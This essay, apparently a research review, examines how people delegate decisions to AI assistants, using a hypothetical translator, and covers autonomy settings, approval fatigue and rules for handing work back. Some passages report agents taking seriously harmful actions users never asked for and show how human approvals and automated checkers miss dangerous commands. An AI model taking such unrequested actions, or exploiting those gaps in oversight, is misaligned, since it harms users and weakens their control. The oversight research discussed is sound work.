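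Purchases have a stricter rule for now. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, reports that users of OpenAI's new payment system see the items, the total and the card before each purchase, and confirm with a check such as a fingerprint. OpenAI expects that people will eventually hand over purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. Such limits resemble Miller's caps on a machine's authority. They would probably protect the translator better than a fingerprint check she completes without reading the details, but a spending limit could still let the assistant buy ink she doesn't need.

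Some products require the user's involvement in certain situations, whatever the user prefers. Anthropic explains in the permissions guide for its browser extension that users can let Claude act freely on a website, but that it will still ask before it downloads a file, enters sensitive information or grants an authorisation. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's agent has a "watch mode" for certain sites, in which the user has to supervise. Few of the experiments with pilots and drivers tested requiring more human involvement, except through scheduled handbacks.

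At work, someone other than the user may set the level. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* states that agents shared within a company need a person's approval by default before they change anything, but the agent's builder can change this setting. A colleague who uses the agent might not know that the builder turned approvals off. Other businesses can impose limits too. Constantin reports that Amazon stops agents from buying on its platform and that United Airlines plans to block them from booking tickets, so the translator would have to book that flight herself even if she had delegated all her travel.

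### What programmers do as they gain experience

In the laboratory, most people picked a level of automation and stayed near it, but those sessions lasted hours. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) follows Claude Code users over months, before the default changed. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. The default at the time required approval of each action, so these people had raised the level themselves.

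Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced people about 9%, where a turn is the stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users no longer checking every step in advance, but watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, by contrast, wrote that they "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the numbers, since experienced users still let about 91% of turns run without interruption.

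The data can't show whether the experienced users supervised well. A user who approves each step can correct the agent by refusing, and seldom needs to interrupt it. Once she turns approvals off, she can stop it only by interrupting. She could therefore interrupt more often even if she were correcting the agent less than before.

Interruptions also don't always reflect vigilance. People most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical context or corrections (32%), but 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the person already had enough help to go on alone. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more input.

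The comparison is also partly between different people. It covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Many people who started at the same time would have stopped using the agent or used it only occasionally. The enthusiasts who remained might have used automatic approval from early on.

Anthropic's own staff show the opposite trend. Between August and December 2025, their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. An agent that makes fewer mistakes needs fewer corrections, so researchers can't judge how well staff supervised it from the number of interventions alone. They would also need to know how many mistakes there were to catch.

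Even a good result might not apply to the translator. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, but to judge whether the assistant has accepted reasonable contract terms, she has to read them with much the same knowledge she would have needed to negotiate them.

### When the agent stops itself

Claude Code also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to clarify vague requests (13%) and to get approval or confirmation (11%).

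When an agent stops to ask a question, it shares initiative with the person within a task, since the agent picks the moment and the person supplies the answer. Anthropic trains Claude to do this when a request is ambiguous, though the company cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The method also depends on the agent recognizing that it is unsure. An assistant preparing a translator's invoice will ask the translator if it doesn't know what the museum agreed to pay, but if it has confidently misread an old email, it will send the wrong invoice without asking.

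Stops of this kind may keep people better informed than requests for permission, because people have to think about their answers. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it submits for approval but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Part of the gap must arise because people can disagree with a plan as a matter of taste, while most single actions are harmless. Still, users who reject that many plans are evidently reading them.

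### How well people check single actions

In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for the habit of clicking "approve" without looking. To see how much protection the clicks offer, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command.

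The testers refused 13.6% of the 1,053 commands. The automatic checker blocked 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only six that the checker had let through, so the two together would have stopped 943.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. The drop looks like complacency building up within a session, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Those who had got through 50 requests before seeing it may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

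The testers also had less reason to care than most users, because the code wasn't theirs and they were paid to finish a session. People may check a command more carefully when it could delete their own work, although the 97% approval rate among real users doesn't suggest that they check very carefully. Anthropic was comparing its own product with the alternative it wanted to replace, and the headline figures don't include how many harmless commands the checker would have blocked.

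Anthropic also used an AI model to grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in automatic mode. People chose the mode themselves at that time, so the two groups may have differed in experience or in the work they were doing.

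The experiment is strong evidence that asking about every action is a poor way to stop dangerous ones, but it doesn't show that people lose nothing when the questions stop. Even when the translator approves a request too quickly, she can learn from a glance at it that a letter is about to go out. The checker might keep her assistant from deleting her client list, but it wouldn't step in just because she hasn't set her own fees since March.

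### Help that varies with the person

The product triggers described so far depend on the action. Researchers have also looked at adapting AI advice to the person receiving it. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), the rate at which each person followed wrong advice stayed stable throughout the study, and personality questionnaires hardly predicted it. A system would therefore have to identify over-reliant users from their behavior, and could then adjust its help during use.

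Measuring whether people rely on an AI too much or too little requires problems with known right answers. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), participants first answer each of 30 problems on their own, then see the recommendation of an AI that is right 71% or 64% of the time, depending on the version. Where the two disagree, over-reliance is the share of cases in which the AI is wrong and the person switches to its answer, and under-reliance is the share in which the AI is right and the person doesn't switch.

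Suppose the translator disagrees with her assistant about 20 job offers. She defers to it on nine of the 12 offers it is right about and six of the eight it is wrong about. Her under-reliance is 3 out of 12, or 25%, and her over-reliance is 6 out of 8, or 75%. The assistant's log would record only that she deferred 15 times out of 20. The total would be the same if she had deferred on all 12 offers it was right about and only three it was wrong about, which would have been far better judgement. Usage data like Anthropic's also doesn't distinguish between these cases.

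A system that varies its help also needs a goal. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) discusses systems that decide, case by case, whether to offer support, with the aim of making the immediate decision more accurate. It cites two studies in which people with such support did better than people or the AI alone. But it attributes overreliance to people's shallow engagement with advice, and suggests that help that makes them think should improve both their learning and their ability to judge bad suggestions. Immediate accuracy and learning can conflict. If the translator is likely to misjudge a royalty clause, a system designed to get today's answer right will give her the answer, while one designed to help her judge next year's clause might ask her to try first.

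*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) points out that an AI that can discuss its advice may help people decide when to rely on it, but earlier studies also found that these discussions can lead people to accept wrong answers. People's opinions of the AI are a poor guide to which is happening. Radiologists rated identical advice lower when it was labeled as coming from AI, but the label didn't change their accuracy or how much they relied on the advice.

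### Users' independence in the developers' rules

Much of what people hand over to AI assistants never passes through a permission setting. When someone asks a chatbot whether to leave a job, there is no action for the person to approve or for a checker to block. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looks for patterns of disempowerment in this wider, everyday use of language models. The main safeguard in such conversations is how the developer has trained the model to behave.

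An agent could deliberately leave some of the work to its user. Feng and colleagues suggest this for the collaborator role, giving the example of someone who practises a language instead of letting AI produce full translations. This suits a person who has said she wants to learn, but it is harder to justify for someone who just wants a letter written.

The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, shows why. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) prefers to let users override as many instructions as possible, to empower them and avoid paternalism. By that standard, an assistant that kept handing work back to the translator against her wishes would be hard to defend.

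The same version separates defaults that only an explicit instruction can override from "guidelines", which context or the user's history can override implicitly. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. Implicit overrides make sense for tone, but they would be risky for deciding how much authority the assistant has. If "ask before accepting a job" were only a guideline, the translator's long run of quick approvals might count as permission to stop asking, whereas the stricter kind of default would require the assistant to keep asking until she told it to stop.

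## What each design would do for a person who hands over decisions

If the assistant keeps asking the translator questions until she tells it to stop, she retains her formal authority, but after a year she may still know little about her own business. Any prediction about how she would fare after a year of static, adaptable or adaptive control is an inference from much shorter studies.

Suppose she starts in January at level 5 under all three designs. The assistant drafts letters, proposes purchases, and recommends which jobs to accept and at what fee, but it doesn't act on any of these until she says yes.

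### From January to December

If the developer fixes the level there, she gets the same kind of request all year. By March she approves most of them unread. The assistant keeps asking anyway, and it doesn't hand any decisions back to her. At the end of the year she would probably know roughly which jobs she had taken, because she saw a request for each one, but she would have set almost no fees herself. She can refuse any single proposal, but to do a whole kind of task again she would have to ignore the assistant's drafts or stop using it. She might also get tired of the requests and move to a product that makes fewer, much as some Codex users switched to a mode that never asked.

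With adaptable control, she can change the level of automation whenever she likes. People in laboratory studies seldom changed it, but more experienced Claude Code users let the agent run without approval more often than less experienced ones did. Her case is closer to that of the Claude Code users, so she might make a few changes, mostly towards more automation.

The translator would probably hand over the work she finds most draining, perhaps haggling over fees, and keep the letters to her favourite clients. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes the danger that one narrow skill is always lost first. It offers no sure remedy, because a system that frees up a lot of people's judgement for harder questions is often the one they ought to use first. It suggests that people reflect on which of their abilities are fading, which may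 help a little. In December the translator could take everything back with a few clicks, if she remembered what she had handed over and could still do it.

Software can prompt that kind of reflection without changing the level of automation. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), feedback that made people reflect on their own thinking led them to leave less of it to an AI assistant. The paper cautions that this may only preserve learning, and that making people better at unaided work than those who never had AI is a further challenge. For the translator, the feedback could be a one-line monthly note that the assistant has set all 14 of her fees since March.

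Under adaptive control, her quick approvals could lead to more automation or less, depending on the developer's aim. If they lead to more, by the autumn the client might be the one who tells her about a new contract. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) suggest a version that returns work to people. They think a delegation system should perhaps occasionally give people tasks it would otherwise give to an AI, accepting a small loss of efficiency to maintain their skills. Without that practice, people may still be able to delegate but lose the ability to judge the results.

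Another part of the proposal could work against this. It would give agents with a good reputation more authority and less supervision, so an assistant with a spotless record might return the least work, even to a user who most needed the practice.

*Proximal State Nudging* (2026) proposes guiding people towards situations they can learn from while keeping their performance high. It is meant for fields such as performance driving and surgical training, where an instructor or a computer can usually tell a good attempt from a bad one. An assistant would find it much harder to tell whether the translator had negotiated well.

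| Design | What she probably still sees in December | What she practises besides translating | What she can take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Every proposal, mostly unread | Very little | Single decisions; whole tasks only by working around the assistant |
| Adaptable | The tasks she has kept | What she enjoys | Everything, if she remembers it and can still do it |
| Adaptive, expanding after approvals | Reports, and perhaps later not even those | Very little | Whatever the system lets her override |
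| Adaptive, returning work | The returned cases in detail, the rest vaguely | What the system picks | Whatever the system lets her override |

The static row's prediction is the safest, since it assumes only that she keeps doing what she already does in March. The last row's is the least certain because it rests on short experiments such as the ten-minute return study, in which people could not get rid of the system if it annoyed them.

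### What a returned decision costs and saves

When the assistant returns a decision to her, she has to spend time on it and may get it wrong. Whether returning decisions prevents more errors than it causes depends on how good the assistant is. The invented figures below show how.

Suppose an assistant makes 200 decisions a month for someone and gets 2% of them wrong, which is four errors. She catches 30% of the errors and misses 2.8. If the assistant instead returns 20 of the 200 decisions to her, it makes 3.6 errors on the other 180. Because she is back in practice, she catches 60% of those and misses 1.44.

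She will also make mistakes on the 20 returned decisions, which nobody checks. Returning them reduces total errors only if she makes fewer than 2.8 − 1.44 = 1.36 errors on them, an error rate below 6.8%.

If the assistant's error rate is 0.5%, then 0.7 errors slip through without the return and 0.36 with it. That leaves room for 0.34 of her own, or 1.7% of the 20. With these detection rates, the limit is always the same multiple of the assistant's error rate:

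her highest acceptable error rate = assistant's error rate × (200 × 0.7 − 180 × 0.4) / 20 = 3.4 × assistant's error rate

So she can be considerably worse than the assistant and still reduce the total. But if she misjudges one decision in 25, returning decisions to her lowers the total from 2.8 to 2.24 with the weaker assistant and raises it from 0.7 to 1.16 with the better one.

The multiple depends heavily on how much her checking improves. If she catches 40% of the remaining errors instead of 60%, it falls from 3.4 to 1.6. If her checking doesn't improve at all, it falls to 0.7, and she has to be more accurate than the assistant, because she would have caught some of its mistakes anyway. Returning more decisions than she needs for practice also lowers the multiple. With 40 returned decisions and the same improvement in checking, it is 1.9.

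The calculation weights all errors equally. An assistant could return only decisions where a mistake would do little harm, such as the wording of a reminder, but she would then get little practice at decisions that matter.

When an assistant is accurate enough, catching its errors is a poor reason to return decisions to the person. Even if she made no mistakes, returning them would prevent about 16 errors a year if the assistant errs 2% of the time, and only about four if it errs 0.5% of the time.

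Skill is a better reason to keep her involved. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model a firm whose AI outperforms its worker when it works but sometimes fails. Keeping the worker involved lowers output now but builds skill that the firm needs when the AI is unavailable or meets a case outside its range. They distinguish the AI's capability, which is how good its output is when it works, from its reliability, which is how often it works. Greater reliability weakens this reason too, because the fallback is less necessary, but greater capability alone does not. If her assistant goes down in the week of a big negotiation, she has to manage without it, however good its advice usually is.

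The model also helps explain who would want a return function. A firm loses part of what it invests in a worker's skill if the worker leaves. The translator is self-employed, so she keeps all the benefit of investing in her own skill. The developer of her assistant gets almost none of that benefit, so it has little commercial reason to build a return function unless customers ask for one.

Who should have authority over a decision doesn't depend on how often the assistant makes mistakes. If an assistant chooses a translator's jobs, it largely determines what kind of translator she becomes, and she may want to decide that herself even if the assistant chooses well.

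### Where she differs from a pilot

The year-long comparison relies heavily on findings from cockpits and control rooms. The situation of a person who hands over decisions to an AI assistant differs from a pilot's in several ways, but not all of these differences make the findings less relevant.

When an autopilot fails, the aircraft usually does something the pilot can see or feel. If an assistant quotes a client a price that is 15% too low, no alarm goes off and the client has no reason to complain. Tomašev and colleagues point out that people may discover errors long after accepting work as finished, and that they can disagree about subjective tasks even with detailed criteria. Much of the research on returning to manual control measures how quickly people respond to a failure, but an assistant's error may produce no noticeable event for them to respond to.

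The best reply is that handing decisions back to her can provide a signal. The assistant could record the fee it would have quoted, let her set her own, and then show her both. She couldn't tell from a large gap which fee was right, but she could investigate it before she had spent a year charging low fees. Pilots don't always get a clear signal either, and the crew of the 747 with the slowly failing engine didn't get one.

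A pilot also works for an airline, which wants the aircraft to reach its destination safely, and a designer can measure performance against that goal. The translator sets her own goals and can change them. If she takes fewer jobs this year, her performance may have slipped, or she may have decided to see more of her children. Liu and Xu hold that people should keep the power to define an AI system's goals and final authority over crucial choices. On that view, an assistant should not treat her output as a sign of whether she is coping.

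This is a strong objection to copying performance triggers from aviation, but it also gives her more reason than a pilot to stay involved. A pilot who stops following what the aircraft is doing still knows where it is supposed to land, whereas people often find out what they want by facing particular choices. If the assistant declines every badly paid offer, as she once told it to, she may never discover that she would gladly have translated a certain poet for half her usual fee.

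Airlines train pilots, test them and take them off duty if they fail. Other employers can do something similar, but nobody does this for a private person with an assistant. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) recommends that organisations train people in the AI's limitations and their own, periodically reassess how much they rely on it, and use software that requires human participation at high-impact points in their work. Singh and colleagues mention employers that make staff handle a minimum number of cases before giving them access to AI.

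One can reply that people rightly need no licence to run their own affairs, since they bear most of the consequences, whereas a pilot's mistakes can kill passengers. The assistant could also provide some training, since it has years of the person's correspondence and could turn old negotiations into exercises. These would help her with technique, but the prices in them would be out of date.

The hardest objection is that the assistant may decide better than she does. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a contest in predicting real events, for the first time. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) describes a separate comparison in which a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, statistically indistinguishable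 from a tie. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every bot, but the translator is not a professional forecaster and would probably lose to the bots on questions of this sort.

To make a decision, she needs conditional forecasts, such as whether the museum would renew its contract if she raised her fee, more than forecasts of whether it will renew. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to thought that in November 2026 AI was still behind the best human forecasters on conditional questions. Even a good conditional forecast can mislead her. If she has charged high fees mainly to rich clients, their willingness to pay is weak evidence of how the museum would respond to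 a higher fee.

This reply may not hold for long, since the same experts expect AI to improve gradually at conditional forecasts, and nobody has shown that the translator is better at them. It is safer to concede the point for decisions with a clear right answer, such as when to reorder ink. Adding her judgement to those decisions may even make them worse. Singh and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people and AI together often did worse than the better of the two alone, especially when the AI was stronger. Her say matters most on whether she wants an outcome, and a forecast of what will happen if she takes a job doesn't settle that.

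A pilot can lose track of a flight within minutes, whereas the translator may lose track of her affairs over years. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) argues that assistants optimised for immediate helpfulness may weaken people's abilities in the long term, and that such losses build up gradually. Sharma and colleagues add that small departures from what a person values can compound, because each one shapes the situations that person meets next. For example, if the assistant accepts several legal contracts for the translator, those clients will recommend her to other legal clients.

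But because the harm is slow, the remedy can be slow too, and decisions could be handed back to her on a schedule. The change is hard to notice because each month looks much like the one before. She would need to compare January with December, for example by looking at a list of the decisions she made herself in each.

### What she asks for and what she would endorse

A person's stated intent is what she asks for or selects in a menu. Her reflective intent is what she would endorse if she knew the relevant facts and had thought about the consequences. An adaptable setting follows her stated intent. If she has told the assistant to negotiate her fees and an adaptive system hands a negotiation back to her anyway, it is acting on a guess about her reflective intent.

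Approval at the time is poor proof that people will stand by what they approved. Sharma and colleagues found signs that approval and later judgement can differ when they looked for conversations with the Claude assistant that might distort people's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In feedback submitted by users, conversations with moderate or severe potential for such distortion got more approval than average. Some people who had sent messages written by the AI later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

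It is also weak evidence that they won't. Severe cases were rare, and the most common type occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations examined. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings might reflect a robust desire to defer. They don't consider deference or the loss of a skill harmful in itself. By their definition, someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars is no less empowered. A lost skill matters to them if the person needed it to see her situation accurately, judge what she values or act on those values.

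That test is useful for choosing which decisions an assistant should return. Filling in invoices looks like navigating by the stars, and the translator can probably forget how to do it without losing much. Choosing jobs is different, because she expresses her values through those choices and discovers them partly by choosing. Setting fees is somewhere in between.

Even with this test, a system that monitors the translator's behaviour can't easily distinguish a lapse from a considered choice, because her approvals would look the same in both cases. Singh and colleagues cite a study in which learners asked for too much help even though they understood the long-term harm. They also cite a mathematical model in which a person who looks ahead can rationally accept losing a skill, because the gains from using AI come sooner.

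If the system hands back work she doesn't want, she loses an afternoon and is rightly annoyed. It could also keep work she does want back, and she may then slowly lose something without noticing. The second mistake might well be more serious, but that alone doesn't give the developer the right to make the first one on her behalf.

Handing decisions back to a person who doesn't want them is open to the charge of paternalism, which means interfering with a competent person's choices for her own good. An airline can make its pilots practise because passengers depend on them and because pilots accept the rule as part of the job. Neither reason applies to a translator who would rather not negotiate. Handing decisions back to her would also undermine its own purpose, which is to protect her authority over her affairs, because the system would have the authority to decide when she is too dependent.

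A defender of adaptive returns could answer that leaving her alone isn't neutral either. The developer chose the starting level, decided how easy it is to raise, and may earn more if she relies on the assistant for everything. That is a good reason to give her a cautious default and a clear monthly report, but it doesn't justify overruling her once she has seen the report and made up her mind.

### A return rule that she sets herself

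The translator could avoid much of this conflict by deciding in advance when the assistant should hand work back. She might tell it to return one fee negotiation in ten and the first contract with every new client, but nothing in the last week of a month. The assistant would then choose which cases to return and when. This is adaptive in operation, because the system lowers its own level of automation. But the translator keeps the invocation authority, since she wrote the rule and can revoke it, and the assistant doesn't have to guess what she would endorse.

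Miller calls this kind of rule a policy. His system for battlefield communications handles conflicts by putting overlapping rules in order, usually from the most specific to the most general, and applying the first one that fits. If a new client's contract arrived on the 29th, the translator would need to have told the assistant which of her rules comes first. In the same system, a superior's policy could set a floor or a ceiling for a subordinate's. A developer could similarly cap the assistant's authority over large payments and leave the translator free to ask to be more involved.

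How the assistant returns a decision also matters. If it hands her a fee negotiation with its own recommendation attached, she will probably approve the recommendation, so it would do better to hold back its figure until she has chosen hers. Tomašev and colleagues suggest keeping people thinking by asking them to give reasons for their judgements or to list in advance what could go wrong. One written sentence about why she chose a fee might be enough without tiring her, and she could reread it a year later.

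It is less clear how easily she should be able to cancel the rule. If one click is enough, she will probably cancel it in the first busy week, when what she says she wants is most likely to differ from what she would want on reflection. If she can't cancel it at all, a choice she made in spring overrides what she wants in autumn, which is a milder form of paternalism. A compromise would let her skip any single return immediately but make her wait a few days to end the rule. She would have to agree to the delay when she set the rule, and it should be short enough that she doesn't get stuck with a rule she has come to hate.

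A rule like this has weaknesses that no delay can fix. She might write it carelessly or accept whatever the developer suggests, and then the developer's default would again decide most of the matter. She would do better to write it after a few months of use than on the first day, since most of the students who arranged their menus badly had not yet seen a good arrangement. She could also pass the negotiations that come back to her to a different AI. Miller concedes that delegation can create more work than it saves, as a rule she has to keep adjusting certainly would.

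Researchers could test the idea fairly cheaply. They could let one group of users set their own rule for when the assistant returns decisions to them, impose the same schedule of returns on a second group as yoked controls, and return nothing to a third. After six months, everyone would handle a week of decisions without the assistant. The first two groups would have had the same practice, so a difference between them would show whether it matters who made the rule. The researchers should also count how many people had cancelled the rule by then, and ask them why. A translator who compares twenty of her own fees with the assistant's and then cancels in a quiet week has given it much better evidence that she wants it to decide than she did by approving its letters unread.
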